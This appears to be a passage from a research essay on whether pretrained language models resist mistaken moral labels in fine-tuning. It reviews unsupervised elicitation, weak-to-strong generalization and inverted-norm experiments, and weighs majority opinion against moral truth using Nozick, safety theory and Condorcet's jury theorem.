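3. If the new label contradicts an old one, change the pair to whichever consistent combination scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it only with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
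5. Repeat, returning to earlier cases as well, so that bad early labels can be corrected.

As an invented example, suppose there are three cases: reading a partner's messages, reading her shopping list, and opening a housemate's bank letters. If the labels are "wrong", "not wrong" and "wrong", the model might predict each from the other two with probability 0.9, giving a sum of $3\log 0.9 \approx -0.3$. If the label on the bank letters is "not wrong" instead, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, and the sum falls to about −3.2. The method would select the first set because the model already associates snooping with "wrong", whatever the source of that association.

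ICM therefore works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. It did very well on more familiar concepts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models trained on ICM labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the true labels.

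Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly scattered errors. Models prompted with these did substantially worse. Labels with the same error rate can therefore have quite different effects, depending on whether the errors match the model's existing beliefs. This is a reason to expect planted errors to have different effects when they match popular opinion.

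### Latent moral reasoning or absorbed opinion

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to morality in January 2026, using four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models did worse. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

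The results on ETHICS were less even. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement on commonsense morality rose from 65% with simple prompting to 86% with ICM, and Mistral's rose from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian items, where the model picks the more pleasant of two situations, Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 52% to 60%.

A further test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, as in "women have the right to equal pay". The base models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases on average and the chat models in 9.85%. With ICM, the error rate was 4.1%.

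Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities, which methods like ICM can bring out. On this reading, the base model can already reason about what makes acts right or wrong, but simple prompting fails to show it. Alternatively, the base model may have learned the verdicts people usually give, and ICM finds the labelling that best fits them. Coherent labels are consistent with both explanations, because popular opinion about everyday acts is fairly coherent too.

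The two benchmarks can't distinguish the two readings either, since their answers are crowd verdicts and both readings predict high scores. The human-rights test has the same weakness. The Declaration is among the most widely quoted moral documents in the world, and a model could have learned from its text alone that everyone should have these rights. ICM also has an advantage on this test that has little to do with ethics. The expected answer for any one right is the same for all 213 groups, and ICM rewards labels that are predictable from each other, so it will tend to remove the exceptions.

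Two explanations for the models' poor performance on utilitarian items have not been tested against each other. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. But one of their sample items seems to require little adding up. It compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles whenever he is caught and one after which he naps without whining. The other explanation is that there was less of a consensus to absorb, because people rarely write down which of two such afternoons is nicer and these items needed only a bare majority of raters.

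The TruthfulQA result is better evidence for the more optimistic reading. If ICM returned whatever most people believe, it should have done badly on questions about popular misconceptions. But these misconceptions are well known, and people who write about them are often debunking them, so the training text may support the true answer even when most people believe the false one. Writers may not have corrected moral errors as often.

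### When the most prominent feature isn't the truth

ICM relies on prominent concepts, so it could go wrong when truth is not the most prominent one. Canavan and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods still find the truth when something else stands out more. In one experiment they took maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a line saying that a professor had arrived at one of the two answers, chosen at random. This stated opinion was a much stronger distraction than changes in style. It lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding exclamation marks to a solution at random usually lowered it by less than 5, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2.

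The political statements mentioned earlier, whose accuracy and leaning were uncorrelated, came from LIAR, a collection from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whether each statement was left-wing and, separately, whether it was factually correct. Every method's answers tracked leaning when the question was about leaning, and all but one method's answers still did when the question was about correctness. The exception combined several readings of the model's internal activity.

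Another experiment mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer and were scored as half-way between true and false. The methods should have been confident only about the maths, but they were often about as confident about the politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

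That method was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model labels some examples, then labels them again with its own earlier labels in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues used it in place of ICM, which needs much more compute, because earlier work had found its labels to be similarly accurate. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about ICM. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and they concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic, since some methods merely learned to tell the two subjects apart.

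The models in these experiments had no training as assistants, so a developer's later adjustments can't explain the liberal answers. The obvious explanation is the pretraining text. Another possibility is the wording of the claims, which GPT-4o mini had helped to adapt. The lean in the text needn't have been large. The older base model davinci was about equally close to liberal and conservative Americans. Repeated labelling could turn even a slight lean into a uniform rule, because each round's labels become the examples for the next. ICM also favours labels that agree with each other. If it works the same way on moral questions, a verdict that only 60% of writers share could be applied to nearly every similar case.

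## How pretraining can outweigh the labels used in fine-tuning

When a planted error contradicts a verdict that the base model already favours, fine-tuning has to overcome that bias to change the model's answer. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when it will succeed, which experiments can test.

### A toy model in log-odds

The log-odds of a verdict are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite verdict. They are zero when the model is undecided, and evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. If a base model gives "wrong" a probability of 95% for reading a partner's messages, its log-odds start at $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. Suppose that each planted "not wrong" label on a case of this kind subtracts 0.3. After $n$ planted labels,

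$$L_n = L_0 - 0.3\,n.$$

This is a toy model. The 0.3 is invented, and real fine-tuning changes a huge number of internal values at once. The table shows the log-odds converted back into the probability of "wrong", for the message case and for a more disputed act that starts at 60%.

| Planted labels | Message case | Disputed act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 93% | 53% |
| 2 | 91% | 45% |
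| 5 | 81% | 25% |
| 10 | 49% | 7% |

Two labels are enough to change the model's verdict on the disputed act, while the message case needs ten. If a researcher planted five errors of each kind, the model would reproduce the errors about the disputed act and resist those about the message, even though the training was identical.

The fixed step of 0.3 is the least realistic assumption. Under the usual training penalty, each label shifts the log-odds in proportion to the probability the model still gives the rejected verdict, so the steps shrink as that probability falls. If the step is 0.3 at a probability of 95% and shrinks in proportion, the disputed act still takes far fewer labels to overturn than the message case, three rather than thirteen.

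The toy model predicts that resistance will increase with the strength of the language model's prior (its lean before fine-tuning) and decrease with the number of planted labels on similar cases. Resistance should also decrease with training time, because a second pass through the data applies every label again. If researchers save copies of the language model during training, they should see the verdicts with the weakest priors change first.

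The arithmetic is the same whether or not the original verdict is correct. If a base model gives "not wrong" a probability of 95% for husbands opening their wives' letters, five correct labels won't overturn that verdict, just as five mistaken ones didn't overturn the verdict on the message case. We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether the 2.94 reflects how often people condemn snooping or some grasp of why snooping is wrong.

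### Errors that correct labels outweigh

So far every label has been a planted error, but most labels in a planted-error test are correct, and those push the other way. With $c$ correct labels and $p$ planted ones on similar cases, the toy model becomes

$$L = L_0 + 0.3\,(c - p).$$

In the earlier example of fifty snooping cases with ten flipped, the labels add $0.3 \times 30 = 9$ to the log-odds. This within-set correction is enough to take a model with no initial opinion ($L_0 = 0$) above 99.9% for "wrong". If the researchers flip all fifty labels, the log-odds fall by 15, which is about five times the prior of 2.94 in the message case and would outweigh it. A prior of that size can change the outcome only when planted labels outnumber correct ones by no more than about ten.

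So a test that randomly flips 20% of the labels reveals very little about the model's prior. Correct labels will outnumber flipped ones in nearly every large group of similar cases, so the model would reject most of the errors regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

Treating all fifty cases as equally similar is another simplification. The label on the message case affects the model's answer to that case more than the label on the case about the housemate's bank letters does. A large model that trains for long enough can also memorise a flipped label as an exception. Within-set correction should therefore be clearer on new cases, which the model could not have memorised.

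Scattered errors are easy for a model to reject because no feature of the cases distinguishes the flipped labels from the others. The model can greatly reduce its penalty by learning that snooping is wrong, and can fit the remaining errors only by memorising each one. Systematic errors are easier to learn because one simple rule, such as "messages are an exception", fits them all.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

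The errors in the founding experiment on weak-to-strong generalization were closer to the systematic kind, because a weaker model made them. Burns and colleagues converted each of their 22 language datasets to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, and split it in half. They fine-tuned a small model on the true labels of one half and had it label the other. A larger model then learned from those flawed labels. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

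$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

The student is the larger model trained on flawed labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

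On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to value judgment. These preferences may depend on matters that pretraining text covers poorly, in which case the prior would have been too weak to help. However, Burns and colleagues list the difference between the tasks as an open question.

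The effect of training time was roughly what the toy model predicts. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the training data, because it had started to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit the flawed labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak requires the true labels.

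The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, perhaps because they have stronger priors or because they are better at recognising which cases are alike, so that correct labels carry over to more of the mislabelled ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may also have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models when data is limited.

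A model that reproduces errors may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a simple linear classifier, with true labels, on the large model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the base model and 78% on the same model after fine-tuning on flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the true answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity. In a moral test, a model might answer "not wrong" about the message case while still internally representing something closer to its old verdict.

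It is hard to tell whether the results hold for moral labels. Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, covering justice, duties, virtues and well-being but not commonsense morality. The charts identify datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so nobody outside OpenAI can pick out the moral ones. EleutherAI names the datasets in its replication, which used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. Llama 3 did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. These exclude the three ETHICS datasets on which even the supervisor was almost perfect.

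### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues also examined the type of error directly. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of SciQ, the set of simple science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could imitate the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor's labels.

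They then replaced those labels with true ones and randomly flipped enough of them to keep the accuracy the same. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, which means it had discarded the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

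The classifiers in this experiment used a fixed representation from pretraining, but they learned which answer to give from the labels alone. A classifier can therefore reject random errors without a prior preference for either answer, as long as the representation places similar cases close together.

Fine-tuning whole language models gave similar results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, and the PGR varied widely between them. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. When the flipped labels were those of the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors, presumably because length is an easy feature to learn.

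This only appears to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that random label errors did more harm than the errors of their unsupervised method when both sets of labels were equally accurate. They compared labels in a prompt, which holds far fewer examples than a training set and so leaves less room for random errors to average out. Their method's errors also came from the model itself. Such errors match what the model would already predict, so learning them changes little.

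In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a line to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They regard this as a warning about future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think and could therefore easily copy human mistakes.

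Models may already be in that position on moral questions. They have read many texts written from different moral outlooks, including mistaken ones. Suppose the planted labels approve of husbands opening their wives' letters, reading their diaries and choosing their friends. These errors fit a familiar view of marriage, and a model could learn that the labels follow that view instead of treating each one as an isolated mistake. It might then learn to reproduce them quickly, despite a strong prior against them. The toy model does not capture this because it gives every label the same effect, regardless of the others.

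### Training a model to trust itself

Burns and colleagues found a way to make students copy fewer errors, called an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\times\text{student's answer}.$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose a planted label marks the message case "not wrong", which counts as 0, while the student still predicts "wrong", which counts as 1. The target is $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. Training therefore moves the student towards a 75% probability of "wrong". The planted error can lower the student's confidence, but it can't change the student's answer unless training on other labels changes it first.

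With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. On a few datasets it had little effect or did some harm, particularly where student and supervisor were similar in size.

The method works when the student's own answers are better than its labels, as was evidently true for most of these language tasks. But if the student has learned a popular moral error, the confidence loss will preserve that error even when the labels are correct. A high score on a moral dataset after this kind of training would partly measure how closely the model's answers still matched those it gave before fine-tuning.

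EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helped with its smaller models. The loss improved results on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI also had a trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, which brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI suggested that many rounds of this might lead a student to whatever pattern is most salient to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the original task. On moral questions, the most salient pattern could well be the popular verdict.

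### When pretraining and the target come apart

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the effect comes from pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They repeated the experiment on copies of two models saved at successive points during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The task was to predict which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, with a smaller model from the same family as supervisor. Early copies, including roughly the first fifteen of Pythia, did not beat the supervisor. Performance then improved and later levelled off.

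So a model's ability to do better than its labels develops during pretraining. All three explanations predict this rising curve, because each involves something a model needs time to learn. Prior-reversion requires it to absorb a consensus, within-set correction requires it to learn which cases are alike, and truth-tracking would depend on concepts it has to learn.

Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, in which each case is a point in a space with many dimensions. The pretraining data vary most along one direction $v$, which stands for the most prominent concept in them. The correct answer depends on another direction $v_*$. The pretraining alignment coefficient measures how close the two are:

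$$\rho = |v^\top v_*|.$$

Both directions have length 1, so $\rho$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if they lie along the same line, 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Pretraining starts the student near $v$, and fine-tuning on flawed labels moves it from there.

Yao and colleagues prove that a student that starts close enough to $v_*$ will stay close to it despite the flawed labels, provided that the supervisor's bias is limited and the training steps are small. The student's error falls at first, then settles at a level that depends partly on that bias. In their simulations, the student beat its supervisor only when $\rho$ exceeded a threshold. A student that started too far away never had a lower error than the supervisor, and even a successful one slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level if training went on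 too long.

For moral labels, $v$ could stand for how strongly people condemn an act and $v_*$ for how wrong it really is. The two may be close for everyday cases such as snooping and far apart for practices that a whole society gets wrong. When they are far apart, the student has a poor starting point, so the model predicts that it can't reliably do better than its labels.

However, the labels in a dataset like ETHICS are majority verdicts, so the target direction is that of popular opinion and $\rho$ will be high almost by construction. We would still not know the angle between popular opinion and the truth.

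Because the coefficient ignores sign, pretraining could also supply the right distinction with the verdicts reversed. Labels that are better than chance would be enough to correct this, since they would identify the harmful end of the axis. It's much harder for labels to correct pretraining that has made the wrong distinction prominent, such as common versus unusual acts instead of harmless versus harmful ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their account greatly simplifies how language models learn, and their experiments used preferences between answers, not moral verdicts.

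Combining a model's prior with its labels can also fail when both are biased. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat the pretrained model and the weak labels as two sources of information about the target. They prove that, under their assumptions, training on a combination of the two generally leaves an error that more data won't remove.

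Suppose an act deserves 0.5 on a blame scale from 0 to 1. If the pretrained model's estimate is 0.8 and the labels are 0.7, every weighted average of the two lies between 0.7 and 0.8, which is too high. If the labels are 0.3 instead, giving the model's estimate a weight of 40% would produce exactly 0.5, but nobody could choose that weight without already knowing the answer.

Somerstep and colleagues also examined label refinement, in which the strong model receives some weakly labelled examples and generates new labels for its own training. This reduces the error but usually doesn't eliminate it, because the model still gives some weight to the outlooks it started with.

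They do describe an idealised procedure that would recover the target. It assumes that the pretrained model is a mixture of "concepts" that includes the right one or ones, but in the wrong proportions. The procedure separates the concepts and uses the weak labels only to decide how to weight them. In a small test, they tried to give GPT-4o mini a particular persona. Training on weak labels made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but only partly transferred the persona. A version of the idealised procedure transferred the persona and kept the answers accurate.

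If a minority of writers have defended a correct but unpopular view, the base model may contain that view as one of its components, and imperfect labels might be enough to select it. Fine-tuning would not help if nobody had written the correct view down, or if the labels selected the popular component instead.

### What labels pass on

If several supervisors are available, it seems natural to learn from the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be a mistake. They study students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed representation, and split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest version,

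$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

Here $e_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and therefore inherits, $e_{\text{out}}$ is the part it filters out, and $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average error is 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

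Randomly flipped labels fall mostly into the filtered part, since almost no rule would reproduce them. Popular moral errors probably belong to the inherited part. People have defended them at length in the pretraining text, so the model has the concepts to represent them.

These students start with no opinion about the answers, so going back to a prior opinion doesn't explain why they improve on the supervisor. Like the SciQ experiment with randomly flipped labels, this theory shows that a model could reject many errors in moral labels without absorbing a moral consensus.

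Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error that they all share. If every supervisor is wrong in the same way, their labels look exactly as they would if the truth were different and they were right. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all the unlabelled data are identical, but the supervisor worth learning from in one is the one to avoid in the other. Even unlimited data of the same kind can't distinguish the two situations. Doing so requires some labels that are known to be correct, and Li and Cai calculate how many.

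Researchers lack such labels in ethics. When all five raters of an ETHICS item agree, they may be right or they may share a mistake, and adding raters from the same population wouldn't show which. The results hold strictly for linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data, but the point about shared errors doesn't depend on how the student learns.

### Inverted moral norms

An experiment on older models comes closer to mistaken moral labels. In *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias in Large Language Models*, Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 15 models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters, to classify actions in Moral Stories, a set of 12,000 short narratives. In each story, someone can follow or violate a norm written by an American crowdworker. The researchers also used an inverted version of the set with opposite norms,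 such as "You should park illegally".

They then checked whether the models still agreed with the original norms by giving them separate prompts, such as "Stealing from others is", and comparing the probabilities of positive and negative words as continuations. The table gives the percentage of norms on which a model agreed with the crowdworkers, averaged over different wordings.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the original norms | After the inverted norms |
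|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 83.8 | 91.4 | 89.1 |
| ALBERT-xxl | 85.8 | 91.9 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.5 | 80.1 | 78.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 85.8 | 90.7 | 45.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 86.8 | 86.2 | 34.1 |
| Mean of all 15 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 63.8 |

Some models adopted the inverted norms, but RoBERTa, ALBERT and LLaMA barely changed their judgments. Correct labels elsewhere in the fine-tuning set can't easily explain this resistance, because the inversion was systematic and left few correctly labelled similar examples to outweigh the errors. The result is therefore more relevant to the influence of majority opinion in the pretraining data than a test with randomly flipped labels would be.

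But these models did not exactly resist their labels, since ALBERT scored 92.6% on the inverted task. It still agreed with 80.2% of the original norms when the question took another form. A model could do this by learning to judge an action against whatever norm accompanies it, without applying that norm elsewhere. The models may have kept their old verdicts because the fine-tuning didn't carry over to other forms of the question, rather than because a strong prior outweighed it.

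The results only partly fit the toy model. GPT-2 large agreed with slightly more of the original norms than RoBERTa-base did at the start, but with far fewer by the end. The starting figures count verdicts and don't measure how confident the models were, so GPT-2's priors could still have been weaker. Training time also mattered less than predicted. In a longer run, RoBERTa-base's agreement had fallen to 77.5% after five passes through the inverted data, and it stayed there for fifteen more. The decline may have ended because labels have little further effect on a model once it predicts them well.

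A multilingual version of BERT agreed with only 37.9% of the original norms before fine-tuning, but with 69.8% of them after fine-tuning on the inverted versions. This is hard to reconcile with any simple account. Kiehne and colleagues think models may learn the form of the training sentences more than their meaning, since an inverted norm often differs from the original by a single word.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. After training on the inverted norms, GPT-Neo gave contradictory verdicts in 76.7% of cases when the researchers changed "Stealing from others is" to "If I were stealing from others that would be". A planted-error test that used only one of these wordings could suggest that a model resists the errors, even if it would reproduce them under the other wording.

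*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) offers a way to study smaller changes. Its benchmark contains more than 1,200 pairs of judgments, each made up of a common description of an act and an unconventional replacement. For example, "cheating on an exam" goes from showing "dishonesty" to showing "creativity". Ripa and Davies try to change one judgment at a time in GPT-2 XL, using fine-tuning and several more targeted editing methods. The benchmark also includes paraphrases of each judgment and neighbouring judgments that should stay the same. Researchers could use a design like this to measure how far a single label moves a verdict, which the toy model simply assumes to be 0.3.

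The benchmark is an imperfect source of planted errors, though, because an edited description can still be true. Another edit replaces "accountability" with "self-incrimination" as what confessing to a mistake demonstrates, but a confession can show both. A model that accepts the new description has changed its emphasis but has not necessarily adopted a mistaken moral verdict.

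## When majority agreement is evidence of moral truth

The confound only matters if following the majority differs from following the truth. A defender of the moral-insight explanation could reply that the two usually coincide. Most people think it's wrong to read a partner's messages, and they are presumably right. A model that returns to their view would then be tracking the truth indirectly, much as someone who consults a good encyclopedia learns facts without doing the research. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what counts as tracking the truth and on how reliable majorities are.

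### What it takes to track a truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from a 1981 book, defined tracking with two conditions. Someone's true belief tracks the truth if

1. they would not hold it if it were false, and
2. they would hold it if it were true, even if circumstances were slightly different.

Philosophers now call the first condition sensitivity and the second adherence. Nozick illustrates adherence with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, the newspapers report it, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick is reluctant to call this knowledge, because the person would have believed the denials too if they had heard them. A model that copies a consensus is in a similar position if the consensus could easily have been different, since the model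 has the right verdict only because of what it happened to read.

Sensitivity works well for particular acts. If the partner had asked the narrator to check her messages while she slept, reading them would not have been wrong, and a model that had learned the popular view in enough detail would not have labelled it wrong. The model's verdict on the original case is therefore sensitive, even though the model copied it from popular opinion.

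Basic principles, such as "it is wrong to invade someone's privacy without a good reason", pose a problem for the sensitivity condition. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths usually think that the basic ones could not have been false, just as seven could not have been an even number. If the principle is true in every possible situation, there is no possible situation in which it is false and the model still believes it. On the standard logic of counterfactual conditionals, the model then meets the sensitivity condition automatically. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, calls such beliefs "vacuously sensitive".

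Sensitivity can't separate good sources of belief from bad ones when it is met automatically. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, imagine Lois, who has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). She then learns that a hypnotist gave her the intuition after tossing a coin. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so her belief is sensitive, yet she should obviously stop relying on the intuition.

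The condition excludes too much if we try to rescue it by considering impossible situations, in which the basic moral truths are different. Clarke-Doane points out that if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did, yet few people would conclude that we don't know there are chairs.

### Safety and explanation

Many philosophers have turned to safety instead. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong about the matter. Lois's belief is unsafe because the coin could easily have landed the other way. For a necessary truth, safety depends only on whether the believer could easily have believed something else.

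Suppose 95% of writers condemn reading a partner's messages. Pretraining the same model on a different selection of web pages would almost certainly produce the same verdict, so if the verdict is true, it is also safe. If writers were split 55 to 45, a different selection could reverse the verdict, so even a true one would be unsafe.

Safety therefore partly supports the defender, but only where the majority is already right. A model pretrained on text from the society where husbands open their wives' letters would call the practice "not wrong" just as consistently across training runs, so this stability doesn't show which of the two models is right.

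Clarke-Doane also proposes Modal Security, the principle that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are sensitive and safe. If this is correct, discovering that a model copied its moral verdicts wouldn't by itself discredit them. We would also need reason to think that the majority could easily have been wrong.

Korman and Locke disagree. In one of their counterexamples, Martians tell Jack that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. The Martians have done no physics. They say this because a deep law of their psychology makes them like the sound of the word "proton", so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of physics could not easily have been different either. Once Jack learns all this, he can still consider his belief safe, but he should give it up.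 Korman and Locke conclude that a belief needs an explanatory link to the facts it is about. Accepting that no such link exists undermines the belief directly, whether or not it is safe.

When a model copies a consensus, any link between the moral facts and its verdict has two parts, one from the facts to what people write and one from their writing to the model. Prior-reversion already supplies the second part. Whether the first part exists depends on why people hold the view. If they condemn snooping because it betrays trust, and betraying trust is what makes it wrong, then what makes the verdict correct also helps explain why the model gives it. If writers in the letter-opening society approve of the practice because husbands own the newspapers, the explanation for their approval has no bearing on whether the practice is right.

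The defender is partly correct, because copying the majority can pass on moral knowledge, as testimony does. But the model would also copy the majority's mistakes, so it would still fail the stricter test of reaching the correct verdict when the consensus is wrong.

### Condorcet's theorem

A famous argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

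$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority is almost always right if voters are even slightly better than chance, and almost always wrong if they are slightly worse. Millions of people have written about moral questions, so the theorem might seem to imply that the pretraining consensus is either an excellent guide to moral truth or a terrible one.

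Opinions in real text are far from independent, because people who write about morals have read each other, quote the same scriptures and repost the same arguments. Suppose 1,001 posts condemn or defend some act, but the posters took their opinions from 11 original writers, with 91 posts following each. The majority of posts is then right only when the majority of the 11 writers is, which happens 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% if all the posters had judged independently.

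Shared biases are worse, because adding people doesn't reduce their effect. Suppose each writer is right 65% of the time on three-quarters of moral questions, but a common prejudice reduces this to 25% on the rest. Each writer is then right 55% of the time on average. A majority of 101 such writers will be right about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if each were independently right 55% of the time on every question. Adding a million more writers would barely change the 75%.

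Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the independence and competence assumptions are in fundamental tension. The example illustrates this. Once we take the prejudice as given, the writers' remaining errors can be independent again. But on the questions it affects, each writer is right only a quarter of the time, so the competence assumption fails.

The competence assumption is also hard to check in ethics. Suppose that 60 of 101 independent voters call an act wrong, and that we started out undecided. The odds that the act is wrong are about 45 to 1 if each voter is right 55% of the time, but about 1 to 45 if each is right 45% of the time. Someone who considers these two levels of competence equally likely learns nothing from the vote about whether the act is wrong.

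Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree had little contact with each other and don't all gain from the same answer. The condemnation of snooping meets the second condition fairly well, because almost anyone could snoop or have their messages read. Approval of husbands opening letters meets it poorly, because the people whose opinions fill the newspapers are the ones who benefit. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) makes a similar point about slavery. The views that survive are likely to be those of powerful and privileged people, who were also the most likely to profit from it.

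### Reasons to expect shared moral mistakes

Slavery is one of many cases in which most of a society's influential voices seem to have been badly wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from such cases that our own society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society had moral blind spots and thought well of itself. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it naive to assume ours is the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents' generation plainly did not.

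We recognise Roman slavery as an error by relying on moral views that are now very widely held. If today's consensus were generally unreliable, we would have little reason to trust it about Roman slavery. The historical record therefore supports the claim that the consensus contains serious mistakes, but not that a typical majority view is likely to be wrong.

Williams's other argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose we are 95% confident that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that the rate of imprisonment is not one either, and so on for 15 independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. Williams thinks the real chance is lower, because a full list would be longer and many of the possible mistakes deserve a probability above 5%. Some are also opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too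 leniently, which makes it harder to avoid both.

The same arithmetic applies to an answer key. If each original label in a planted-error test had a 95% chance of being correct, flipping 2,000 of them would accidentally correct about 100. The number is probably much lower for ETHICS, because majorities are likely to be most reliable on the uncontroversial cases it contains.

Some shared moral mistakes may have evolved before any society existed. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth. They compare learning this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Some of these arguments target all moral beliefs, and others target only particular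 ones, such as the belief that we should favour our own species.

If one of the narrower arguments succeeds, it creates a problem for the jury theorem. Text from many unconnected societies would help cancel out local prejudices, but an evolved bias would affect writers everywhere. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation even though it had a common cause.

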